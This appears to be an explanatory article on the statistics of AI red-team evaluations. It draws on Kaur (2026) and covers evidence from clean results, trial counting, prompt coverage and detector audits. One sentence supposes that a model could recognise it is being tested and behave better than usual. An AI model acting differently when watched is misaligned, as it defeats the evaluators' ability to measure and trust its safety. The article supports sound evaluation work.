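A clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, according to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. It compares two possible harm rates, 1% and 0.5%. The chance of no harmful outputs is (1 − p)^520, and the chance of exactly one is 520 × p × (1 − p)^519:

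| Result in 520 prompts | Chance if the rate is 1% | Chance if the rate is 0.5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful outputs | 0.54% | 7.4% | 13.7 |
| One harmful output | 2.8% | 19.3% | 6.8 |

A clean result is 13.7 times as likely at the lower rate. Kaur converts the ratios to bits by taking the base-2 logarithm, which gives 3.78 for the clean result and 2.77 for the single harmful output. On that scale, the clean result provides about 1.4 times as much evidence as the harmful output.

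But both results are evidence for the lower rate. At a harm rate of 1%, one would expect about five harmful outputs in 520, so finding just one suggests that the rate is lower. The paper's abstract describes a clean sheet "outweighing a single reproduced failure", which could give the mistaken impression that the single failure is a sign of danger here, but Kaur explains the change of direction in the body of the paper.

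For lower rates, Kaur's formulas give:

| Rates compared | No harmful outputs | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Favors the lower rate, 13.7 to 1 | Favors the lower rate, 6.8 to 1 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | Favors the lower rate, 3.7 to 1 | Favors the lower rate, 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | Favors the lower rate, 1.7 to 1 | Favors the higher rate, 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | Favors the lower rate, 1.3 to 1 | Favors the higher rate, 1.5 to 1 |
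| 0.01% and 0.005% | Favors the lower rate, 1.03 to 1 | Favors the higher rate, 1.95 to 1 |

With 520 prompts, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%. Below that, the failure is stronger, and for very rare harms the clean result is almost no evidence of safety. Above it, the clean result is stronger, but a single failure points towards danger only up to about 0.27%, so the clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only in the narrow range between those two rates.

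The calculation assumes that the harm rate has one of two fixed values, one half the other, and that the prompts are independent. The rates also include only the harm that the scorer detects. If the scorer's sensitivity were 20%, true rates of 1% and 0.5% would produce flag rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, and the clean result's ratio would fall from 13.7 to 1.7.

Whether a clean result is strong enough depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the two rates equally likely. The regulator would need a ratio of 100 to 1 before release. That takes 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, but 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

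A single failure can also show that the model is able to produce the harmful output. If the failure is reproducible and the chance of a false finding is 1%, Kaur's ratio in favor of the model being able to produce it is 100 to 1. A clean result is only weak evidence that the model can't, because a model that produces the output very rarely would usually pass too. If one occurrence would be catastrophic, whether the model can produce the output probably matters more than the exact rate.

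### What counts as a trial

The n in the formulas is the number of independent trials, which can be much smaller than the number of outputs. Benchmarks often contain many prompts written from the same template, and a model that handles one safely will probably handle the others safely too. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 and the correlation within groups is 0.1, the adjustment for repeated runs described earlier divides 520 by 3.4, which leaves about 153 independent trials. The bound for a perfect detector then rises from 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur cautions that this adjustment is an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the grouping where it matters.

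With zero flags, the evaluator can't estimate the correlation from the results, because every output has the same verdict. The estimate has to come from earlier tests that did produce flags, and it may not carry over to the current test. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, notes that such correlations vary between research settings and recommends considering a range of values.

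Kaur's discussion of Anthropic's Claude 2 model card shows how much the choice of what counts as one trial can matter. Anthropic tested 328 prompts with five responses each and reported four prompts with a harmful response. If there had been none, the upper bound on the harmful-response rate would have been 0.18% when counting all 1,640 responses as independent, and 0.9% when counting prompts. When a human tester keeps adjusting an attack based on the model's answers, Kaur counts the whole attempt as one trial, even if it takes 100 messages.

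### When the test prompts don't represent use

A result of zero flags limits the violation rate only for outputs like those tested. Suppose 10% of a customer-service agent's real conversations are in languages that the test left out. A perfect detector finds no violations in 100 test conversations, so the rate in the covered languages is at most 3%. If the agent broke the rules in every conversation in the other languages, the overall rate could be as high as 0.9 × 3% + 10%, or 12.7%. Testing more conversations in the covered languages could not bring this upper bound below 10%.

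Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A measure of similarity in meaning gave nearly the same result. So the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary use, but they may resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

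If the test prompts are more likely to cause violations than real ones, the upper bound on the violation rate also holds for real use, though it is probably too high. But a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, and then zero flags would be misleading however hard the prompts were.

### Planted events

The planted violations described earlier can also show that a detector was working during the test that produced the zero, if the evaluator mixes them with the ordinary conversations and leaves them out of the final count.

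If the detector flags all 20 of 20 planted violations, its sensitivity is at least 83% with 97.5% confidence. If it then flags none of 100 conversations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 4.4%. If it flags only 14 of the 20 planted violations, the lower limit on sensitivity is 46% and the upper bound on the violation rate is 7.9%. Both upper bounds are too low if natural violations are harder to detect than planted ones, as they often are.

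Planted violations test only the detector. Kaur recommends running the test on a model known to have the problem to find out whether the prompts can provoke a violation. If that model also gets a clean result, the test can't reveal the problem, even with a perfect detector.

### How to report zero flags

Medical researchers have long had to report studies with no adverse events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for such events, how many patients they followed, and for how long. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system* gives an upper limit on the event rate for each count of zero, and adds that these limits "do not establish that the true event rate equals zero".

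AI developers often omit even the basic counts. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one yes-or-no harm result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number tested.

If nobody has measured the detector's sensitivity, a report could read: "The detector flagged none of 100 conversations. We don't know what share of violations it misses, so this result doesn't limit the violation rate." With a good audit, the evaluator can make a stronger claim:

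"The detector flagged none of 100 independent test conversations about refunds. In an audit of similar conversations, it caught 160 of 200 known violations (80%), so the true violation rate in conversations like these could be as high as 5% (95% upper bound, accounting for uncertainty in the detector's sensitivity)."
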